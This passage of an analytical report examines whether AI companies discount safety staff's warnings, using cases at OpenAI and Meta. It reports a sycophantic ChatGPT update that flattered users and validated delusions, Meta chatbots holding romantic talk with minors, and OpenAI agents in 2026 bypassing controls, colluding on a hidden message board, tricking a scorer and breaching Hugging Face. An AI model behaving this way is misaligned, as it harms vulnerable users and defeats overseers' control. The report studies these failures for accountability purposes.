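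Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). According to the memo, the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep embedding outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts.

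Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but its statements are not entirely consistent. It told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, of several violations without linking the firings to contact with METR. It told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, in NPR's paraphrase, which suggests that this work was part of the case. Wang's own account confirms that she opened a message she should not have seen, so OpenAI did not invent that incident, whether or not the penalty was fair. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, as saying that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that the kind of information involved was crucial to judging whether such a drastic step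 was justified.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that until the week of the firings, employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They do not complain that executives disbelieved them. If their account of the motive is right, OpenAI punished them because their words could have consequences outside the company. Washington Mutual's managers seem to have kept Cathcart away from the board for a similar reason.

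Their jobs may also have mattered because safety staff who work with outside evaluators routinely handle sensitive material and share some of it, which exposes them more than most colleagues to accusations of mishandling it. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. When rules are unsettled, an honest employee can overstep them, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic can easily find a violation. Either way, the remaining staff learn to say less to outsiders.

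### Sorting the complaints

The twelve people made several kinds of complaint, and a few made more than one.

| Person | Job | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Co-led superalignment research | Override, lack of resources |
| Kokotajlo | AI governance research | Limits on publishing |
| Aschenbrenner | Safety research | Retaliation, disbelief |
| Brundage | Advice on readiness for AGI | Limits on publishing |
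| Sharma | Led safeguards research | Override |
| Hitzig | Research on models, pricing and early safety policy | Override |
| Beiermeister | Headed product policy | Disputes the reason for dismissal |
| Coxon | Model training | Override, disbelief |
| Robinson | Safety transparency | Override, lack of resources |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Safety research and programme management | Retaliation |

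Five of the twelve describe being overruled and four describe retaliation. Two complain of a lack of resources, two of limits on publishing and two of not being believed. None says the company dismissed a warning because warning was their job. Aschenbrenner's account of the questions about his team's loyalty comes closest.

Employees may never learn that an executive discounted their warnings because of their role, so finding no accounts of this is weaker evidence than it looks. An executive who privately thinks the safety team always says this has good reason to reply politely that the concern is valid but competitors are close behind. The employee would then describe the warning as overridden rather than discounted. Classifying some of the accounts also requires judgment. When Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat, he could have meant that the leaders believed his team but preferred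 products, or that they never took the team's worries very seriously.

Coxon trained models and Hitzig worked partly on pricing, yet their complaints closely resemble those of people whose whole job was safety. This is some evidence that the companies discounted warnings mainly because of pressure to move fast and make money, rather than because warning was the staff's job.

### Whether the leavers are typical

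People who resign in protest have usually lost an argument. Suppose a company's safety staff give 200 warnings in a year, the executives act on 180 of them, and only people with a rejected warning resign over it. Every resignation letter would then describe a rejected warning, even though the company acted on 90% of warnings. Outsiders can't work out the real proportion. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, a Tom's Guide article about another departure, points out that the public doesn't know how often a warning has changed a launch.

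Some readers suspect the motives of staff who leave. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay, one commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That seems reasonable. Wealth makes it easier to speak out, which helps explain when people do so, but it doesn't make their claims less likely to be true. Former staff who still hold shares also lose money if their warnings damage the company.

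The best check on the leavers' accounts is to ask people who stayed, such as Hubinger and Marks. When Leike's team broke up in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that many dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on safety, and raised the question of whether they shared their departed colleagues' concerns. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by Nolan's count, had signed a letter calling for ways to slow the automated development of AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. So the leavers' fear about the pace of development is common among people who kept their jobs. But a signature doesn't show how managers responded to the signer's own warnings.

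Interview studies address that question more directly. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people at technology companies whose job was to bring ethics into product development. It identifies three obstacles: ethics was hard to prioritise when work revolved around product launches, hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and hard to sustain when companies kept reorganising their teams. People who raised problems took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds. Robinson's sprints fit the first obstacle. OpenAI's record fits the third, since it broke up the superalignment team and Brundage's team in 2024, and a seven-person team devoted to its founding mission in February 2026, as Tech Brew reports.

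To safety staff, the second obstacle could look much like a role discount. When a product manager gives more weight to a figure for expected growth than to an ethics specialist's unquantified concern, the specialist may feel that nobody takes the ethics team seriously, even if the manager would have passed over such a concern from anyone. If the lack of a number is the reason, a red team that can report how often an attack succeeds should fare better than a colleague who warns about the company's direction.

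*It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews to study software engineers more broadly. Most such engineers are not employed to raise ethical problems, so they provide a rough comparison group, which the bank filings lacked. Like ethics staff, they often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and they named the company's incentives and their own insecurity as obstacles. Neither study tested how managers weigh the same warning from different people, and neither concentrated on the few companies that build the most advanced models. But if engineers with no assigned duty to object face much the same obstacles as ethics staff, giving safety staff a different job title would probably not lead companies to act on many more of their warnings.

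## The testers who doubted a ChatGPT update in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Some of the company's testers had thought before the launch that something was wrong with the update. Companies rarely explain why they went ahead despite a warning, but OpenAI published an account of what the testers felt, the evidence in favor of launching and why it went ahead.

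The fault is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's pattern of pursuing human approval above all else. VentureBeat (2025) collected examples that users had posted. In one, ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

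### What the update changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts a model's personality. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include measures of whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

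The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

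### What the tests measured and what the testers felt

OpenAI tested the new version in several ways. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
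| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the versions considered |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across in conversation with experienced model designers | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

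The safety result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but no sycophancy test in its launch process.

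OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. On the day OpenAI's account came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

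The good A/B result was weak evidence against the testers' doubts because flattery improves such results. OpenAI had both trained and tested the update partly on users' ratings. According to The Decoder, researchers had also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of choices that users made between pairs of answers. Suppose users like 90% of flattering updates and 80% of sound ones. A good A/B result would then slightly raise the odds that the update was flattering, by a factor of 90/80, and wouldn't show that the testers were mistaken.

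The executives' decision was partly defensible. In the newsletter Interconnects AI, Nathan Lambert writes that strange models are common in AI development, that it is hard to say exactly what is off about one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Lambert estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. With that many, something will nearly always look odd, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But a model can pass maths and coding tests and still flatter people, so most of the favourable signals had no bearing on the testers' worry.

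### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company clearly saw a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman announced that free users had the earlier version back and paying users would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

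OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts, which it disclosed in the fuller account on Friday, May 2. If OpenAI had stopped at the first explanation, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that anyone had warned it, and the episode would have looked like a gap in testing.

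OpenAI also wrote that it had expected a fairly subtle update. If executives thought any mistake would be small and easy to reverse, they may have overridden the warning rather than discounted it. The company didn't give this as its reason, but it would fit David Robinson's later complaint that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and then fixing them.

### Two versions of the warning

The Times investigation makes the testers' warning sound much more definite than OpenAI does. Staff knew the new version as HH. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried it before the launch. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

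OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times relied on unnamed employees who spoke months later, after the testers had been proved right. OpenAI wrote within days of the rollback, but had an interest in making the warning sound vague. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the testers may have used the word among themselves while their formal feedback mentioned only tone.

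If so, the warning lost some of its content before it reached the people who decided. If those people knew about the Slack channel, calling the testers' doubts subjective is a weaker excuse for the decision. In an afternoon, the people deciding could have described some terrible ideas to HH and compared its replies with the old version's.

### The testers' job and the missing number

OpenAI said it gave the doubts little weight because the testers had only their judgement, while scores supported the update. Consistent with that explanation, the company then began building tests for sycophancy, presumably because it thought a bad score would have carried more weight.

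The testers' doubts were also unlikely to be discounted just because raising doubts was their job. OpenAI describes its spot checkers as experienced model designers, and the Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Because they were partly builders, their doubts should have been more surprising than a red team's. OpenAI runs red-team exercises for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so this update may never have gone to a red team.

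OpenAI says that hands-on testing by red teams and in high-level safety checks had "always" counted in its final decisions, and that it learned from this episode to treat personality the same way. By this account, the people with the most obviously safety-related jobs got the most credence, which is the reverse of a role discount. But this is the company's own claim, and several of the safety staff who left would probably dispute it.

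The testers' job could still have counted against them in another way. They had designed ChatGPT's tone and were objecting to a change in it, so a manager could easily have put their objection down to taste or attachment to their own work. Nothing in either account shows that anyone did. On the available evidence, OpenAI discounted the warning mostly because of its form, and little or not at all because of the testers' role.

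An earlier dispute at OpenAI fits this reading. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, worried about people relying on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Krueger tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Studying such risks was Krueger's job, but she had examples that her colleagues could read. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish that those examples changed the policy.

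The testers' doubts may also have deserved some discount. OpenAI hasn't said how often they had disliked a version that turned out to be fine, and a record of major launches would be too short to show this. By its own count, the company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Testers who object to 30% of good updates would raise no objection to four good ones in a row about 24% of the time, so even a perfect record over four launches would be weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

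### A measure of quality that was also a business goal

Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to HH daily. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI watches whether people return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

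Frequent use can also be a bad sign. In a study that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 2024, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a rising return rate is a doubtful measure of whether a model is good for people.

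The return rate also makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI discounted the testers' doubts or overrode them. An executive who took the rate as evidence of quality and one who wanted it to rise for commercial reasons could both truthfully have said that they launched because of positive signals from users.

OpenAI's next step looks more like an override. It replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the Times reports that GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

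### Harm to users

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions for tying a noose. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

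HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Raine's conversations about suicide began before its release. The cases are better evidence for a general fear of chatbots that agree too readily than for the testers' doubts about one version. They also show the risk of going back to GG, which remained the default model.

Altman has said serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

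### OpenAI's new launch rules

In its May account, OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates:

- explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking it
- blocking a launch on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good
- sycophancy tests in the launch process, and more weight for spot checks
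- in some cases, an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback
- public notice of even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The promise about qualitative signals matters most, because a sycophancy test will catch only sycophancy. A tester will probably also first notice the next unfamiliar fault as a feeling that something is off. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or how strongly, so executives can still dismiss a particular doubt as too slight to count.

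OpenAI did make ChatGPT less sycophantic. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Times that after he gave a talk in June on protecting vulnerable users, colleagues came to tell him how much the work mattered. Their response suggests they didn't discount his concerns because of his job, though they were not being asked to delay anything.

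That August OpenAI also moved the Model Behavior team, of roughly 14 researchers, into the larger group that trains models after their initial development. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that the team now answers to that group's head, and that its founding leader, Joanne Jang, was leaving that role. The change may let the team catch faults earlier, but people who judge updates now report to the person responsible for producing them. Washington Mutual created a similar conflict when it had divisional risk chiefs report partly to the heads of their divisions.

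Commercial pressure soon returned. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later went against some users' wishes by announcing that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. It risked little by doing so, since only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026).

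A launch that OpenAI blocked because testers disliked a model with good scores would be better evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no such case in the seven months after the promise, though a company has little reason to announce one. OpenAI shelved a launch in October 2026, but that model had failed safety tests, so the case doesn't show whether testers' doubts alone would block a launch.

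Legal proceedings may eventually make the Slack messages from April 2025 public, which could show how clearly the testers described the flattery and what the people who approved the launch said in reply. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. In October, eight states sued, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and had then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and will keep adding to them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that families of people who died are pursuing their own cases in San Francisco.

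## Meta's child-safety staff and romantic chatbots

The messages in which OpenAI's testers discussed the flattering update are still private, but in January 2026 a lawsuit made public parts of similar messages at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had released AI companions, chatbots with their own personalities that people talk to for company, in early 2024. Some of its safety staff objected to companions that could hold romantic or sexual conversations, especially where minors were involved.

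New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over the dangers its platforms pose to children, and the chatbots were a late addition to the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that at a hearing on November 7, 2025, three months before the trial, Torrez won a dispute over including chatbot records. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" in the time left.

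### What the staff objected to

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote about chatbot companions that would let adults have a romance with a character under 18. Sinha did not think creating and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible", according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to block these characters because "it sexualizes minors". Warning about dangers to children was part of both their jobs.

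Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, did not work in child safety, but he feared that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual conversation. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, adding that a backlash was inevitable.

Sinha and Clegg were mostly saying that Meta should not offer a certain kind of product, rather than making a prediction that might turn out to be false. An executive could accept every fact they mentioned and still disagree, so a false-alarm rate is little help in weighing such an objection. An executive could still apply a role discount to it, for instance by assuming that child-safety staff are bound to be prudish, but would be discounting their values rather than their evidence.

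### What Zuckerberg decided

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made at least some of the decisions. The state's filing cites no message or memo that he wrote, so it relies on colleagues' accounts of his views.

| Limit | Zuckerberg's position, as colleagues reported it in early 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| No underage romantic characters for adults | In favour | In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters |
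| No sexually explicit talk with minors | In favour, at least for younger teenagers | The same article found sexual role-play open to all ages |
| No romance with minors | None reported, but staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use | Meta's written rules allowed it until August 2025 |
| A way for parents to turn the chatbots off | Against | Meta withdrew the companions from teenagers in January 2026 |

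Zuckerberg therefore agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage characters. The reported messages don't show that he read their exchange, but he took a position on the same question within weeks. Someone's proposals had evidently reached him, because according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed".

According to the same summary, which gives the only reason on record, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the "narrative" around "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and to let adults have racier conversations about subjects such as sex. He seems to have overridden the warnings because users' freedom mattered more to him. But a company chooses a narrative to explain itself to other people, and its private reasons may differ. He may also have wanted people to use the product more, though none of the reported messages attributes that motive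 to him.

The push for parental controls failed more abruptly. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning the company's generative AI, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee doesn't mention any argument that the controls were unnecessary or that the danger was small. Better evidence from the safety staff probably wouldn't have changed those leaders' answer once they had cited the chief executive.

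The failure over underage characters is harder to explain, because Zuckerberg had apparently accepted the warning. Meta may have given his instruction a low priority, or its engineers may have been unable to make the chatbots obey it. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. A failure rate near that would make a sensible rule ineffective even if everyone at the company supported it. But unless Meta had run those tests by early 2024, they are better evidence that the staff were right to worry than that Zuckerberg knew how badly the limits would work.

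### Rules that changed when a reporter asked

Meta's written rules for its chatbots also allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*). The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, ran to more than 200 pages, and its examples included compliments on an eight-year-old's body (The Decoder, 2025).

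Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to Global News. So not everyone whose job was to check the company's plans objected. An executive who wanted to allow romantic conversations could have cited the ethicist's approval, and would have had less reason to think that staff in such roles oppose everything.

Meta confirmed that the document was real, removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Horwitz asked about them, and said they had been included in error. That explanation may be true of the examples about young children, but it is harder to believe about teenagers, because the messages from March 2024 describe staff deliberately working on romance chatbots for under-18s.

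If executives had doubted the safety staff's warnings, it should have taken new evidence about the chatbots to change their minds. A reporter who asks a company about its own document gives it little evidence about its product, but he does raise the prospect of a scandal, which makes going ahead riskier. Meta's quick change therefore fits the view that executives overrode the warnings better than the view that they discounted them, unless senior executives had not known what the document allowed. Publicity didn't always work so fast, however, since the passages stayed in the document for about four months after The Wall Street Journal's article.

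Outsiders had less success before the scandal. Senator Markey's office says that he warned Meta in 2023 about chatbots and young people and that the company disregarded him. After Horwitz's report, Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of the standards and said he intended to find out who had approved them (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Any comments on those drafts could show whether child-safety staff objected to the worst passages and what answer they got.

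Meta later blocked romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, days before the filing became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version.

### Whether the objectors' job counted against them

In the messages that Reuters quotes, nobody attributes an objection to the objector's job or team, for example by writing that child-safety staff always object or that Davis would be expected to. The attorney general does identify the objectors by team, alleging that Meta rejected the advice of its "integrity staff", but that is the state's argument, not an executive's statement.

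The filing quotes no executive dismissing the staff's warnings because warning was their job. This is stronger evidence against a role discount than the lack of such a remark in the accounts of people who left OpenAI and Anthropic, who might never have heard what executives said about them in private. Colleagues writing to one another have less reason to be polite. The state's lawyers also had a motive to find and include such a remark, because a jury would probably dislike a company that mocked its child-safety staff for doing their job. If a reader starts with a 50% estimate that executives applied a role discount, and thinks a role discount would have produced a quotable remark 40% of the time, finding no remark lowers that estimate to about 38%.

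It shouldn't fall much further than that. Zuckerberg was the person most likely to have applied a role discount, and the filing doesn't quote him directly. People also say things in meetings that they would not put in an email, particularly at a company that states are already suing. An executive who talks about "non-censorship" may have come to see the safety staff as censors. That would be close to a role discount, although the reported words are about the restrictions, not the people who proposed them.

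Clegg's email provides a rough comparison because he was not on the safety staff. His objection was no more effective than theirs on teenagers' access, which Meta kept in place for about a year after he left. If executives had discounted warnings mainly because they came from child-safety staff, a head of global policy should have had more success. But a head of policy is also paid to foresee political trouble, so colleagues could have discounted his warning of a backlash for that reason.

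### Messages written at the time and memories given later

Like Vanasek's memos at Washington Mutual, the messages from Sinha and Davis are free of hindsight. The two wrote them before anyone had found sexualised characters on Meta's platforms, whereas a former employee may honestly remember an old warning as clearer than it was. They were also writing to each other about work still under way, and were not disputing a dismissal.

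Messages are also imperfect evidence. The one about parental controls is an employee's report of what the AI group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided, and the account could have changed at each step. Lawyers for one side also chose which messages to cite. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit companions not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage ones for romance. According to Finviz, he also argued on X that the documents contradict the Reuters headline, which said Zuckerberg had blocked curbs.

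Stone is partly right. Zuckerberg supported two limits and opposed another, which is less damning than the state's account. But Stone did not explain the refusal of parental controls. Meta also has the messages the state left out and could publish any that change that account, though its lawyers may have had good reasons for keeping them private during a trial.

The Star's *Jurors wade through evidence in Meta trial about social media risks* (2026) reports that the New Mexico jury received thousands of pages of documents as well as testimony from whistleblowers who had left the company. One of them, Arturo Bejar, had run an engineering team responsible for protecting users and later advised Instagram. He testified that the product excels at matching people with whatever they want to see, and that it works just as well for someone looking for little girls.

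*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, which New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued in August 2026, pairs Bejar's testimony with an internal document from June 2019. The document reported that 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who try to win children's trust in order to abuse them, were teenagers. Bejar made the mechanism easy to understand, and Meta's lawyers could question him about it. The document's figure and date prove that somebody at Meta knew. A dated document is usually more useful for working out why a warning failed, but someone who was in the room may be the only source for a remark that nobody wrote down.

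People who stay at a company can also testify, but under different pressures from those who leave. Hughes (2026) reports in *Meta's Antigone Davis draws on personal experience in New Mexico trial testimony* that Davis, still Meta's global head of safety in March 2026, gave the jury a personal view of how the company was working to help its users. So at least one of the objectors kept her post for two years after objecting. Her testimony and her 2024 message can both be sincere, but only the testimony put her in the awkward position of speaking publicly about an employer on trial.

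### The judgment and the settlements

On March 24, 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times by misinforming young people about the risks of its platforms. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. After a second phase of the trial, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people's mental health.

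Little of the judgment concerns chatbots. Biedscheid relied on an expert in online child exploitation for his finding that users have sexualised conversations with them, and he did not mention the objections of Meta's own staff. But he dismissed the idea that nobody could have foreseen the problem. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, and then expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as intended.

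He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Adults there may not use a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which covers what Sinha and Davis had wanted to block two and a half years earlier. The order lasts five years, not counting time spent on any appeal as long as Meta posts a bond.

The two awards total $942 million. The Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the company earned $942 million in less than six days. A $25 billion ruling against Meta in New Mexico that October came from a separate data privacy case, covered in Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

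Later in August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The multistate case mainly alleged that Facebook and Instagram had features that drove compulsive use by children, not that the chatbots were romantic. The multistate agreement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it. In November, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still said Meta would "potentially" pay the total of about $18 billion.

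Fortune (2026) reported before the second phase of the trial that Torrez had also wanted a court-appointed monitor who could receive confidential reports from Meta's employees. Biedscheid refused because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would check and by what standard. The multistate settlement does require an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). If that access extends to the chatbots, state officials could learn of an objection like Sinha's while Meta is still deciding what to release. New Mexico officials had to sue to learn of Sinha's objection, and the public saw the message two years after Sinha wrote it.

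## Warnings at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Because of the attack, a warning from two OpenAI employees became public sooner than Sinha's had at Meta. The attack happened during testing, so the employees had been questioning how OpenAI ran its tests, not whether it should release a product.

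### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running under reduced safeguards. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned from the agents' records. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed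 five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining the agents' behaviour. They did not assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough, the question the two employees had asked.

### Two emails and the executives' answer

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new safeguards followed. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman first reported the emails in The New York Times in September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part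 of their article.

The headline is slightly misleading, because the executives didn't ignore the warning. They replied with a reason for going ahead, so it had clearly reached people with authority. According to the Times, they did not dispute that the monitoring was poor, which suggests they overrode the warning. The Times report is also better evidence than most accounts from former employees, because the reporters saw messages written before anything had gone wrong.

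But the Times paraphrases the answer, and an executive could have cited the schedule whether or not they believed there was a danger.

The employees' jobs are not public. Executives may have discounted the warnings because of the employees' role if they worked on safety or security, but it is hard to see how that could have happened if they trained models. The Times does not name the executives who answered either. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the Times investigation, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Stuckey's own job is security, so if he was among those who answered, he is unlikely to have dismissed the employees merely for having a similar job.

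The two employees also said colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company either did nothing or acted too slowly. Executives who hear the same complaint for months without a disaster may start to discount it. Nobody has published how many such complaints there were or how many turned out to be baseless.

### Signs that appeared during the tests

OpenAI's staff also had more direct evidence of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's technical report.

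| When | Warning or sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees write that monitoring is inadequate | Top executives | Cited the release schedule |
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | Raised no alarm |
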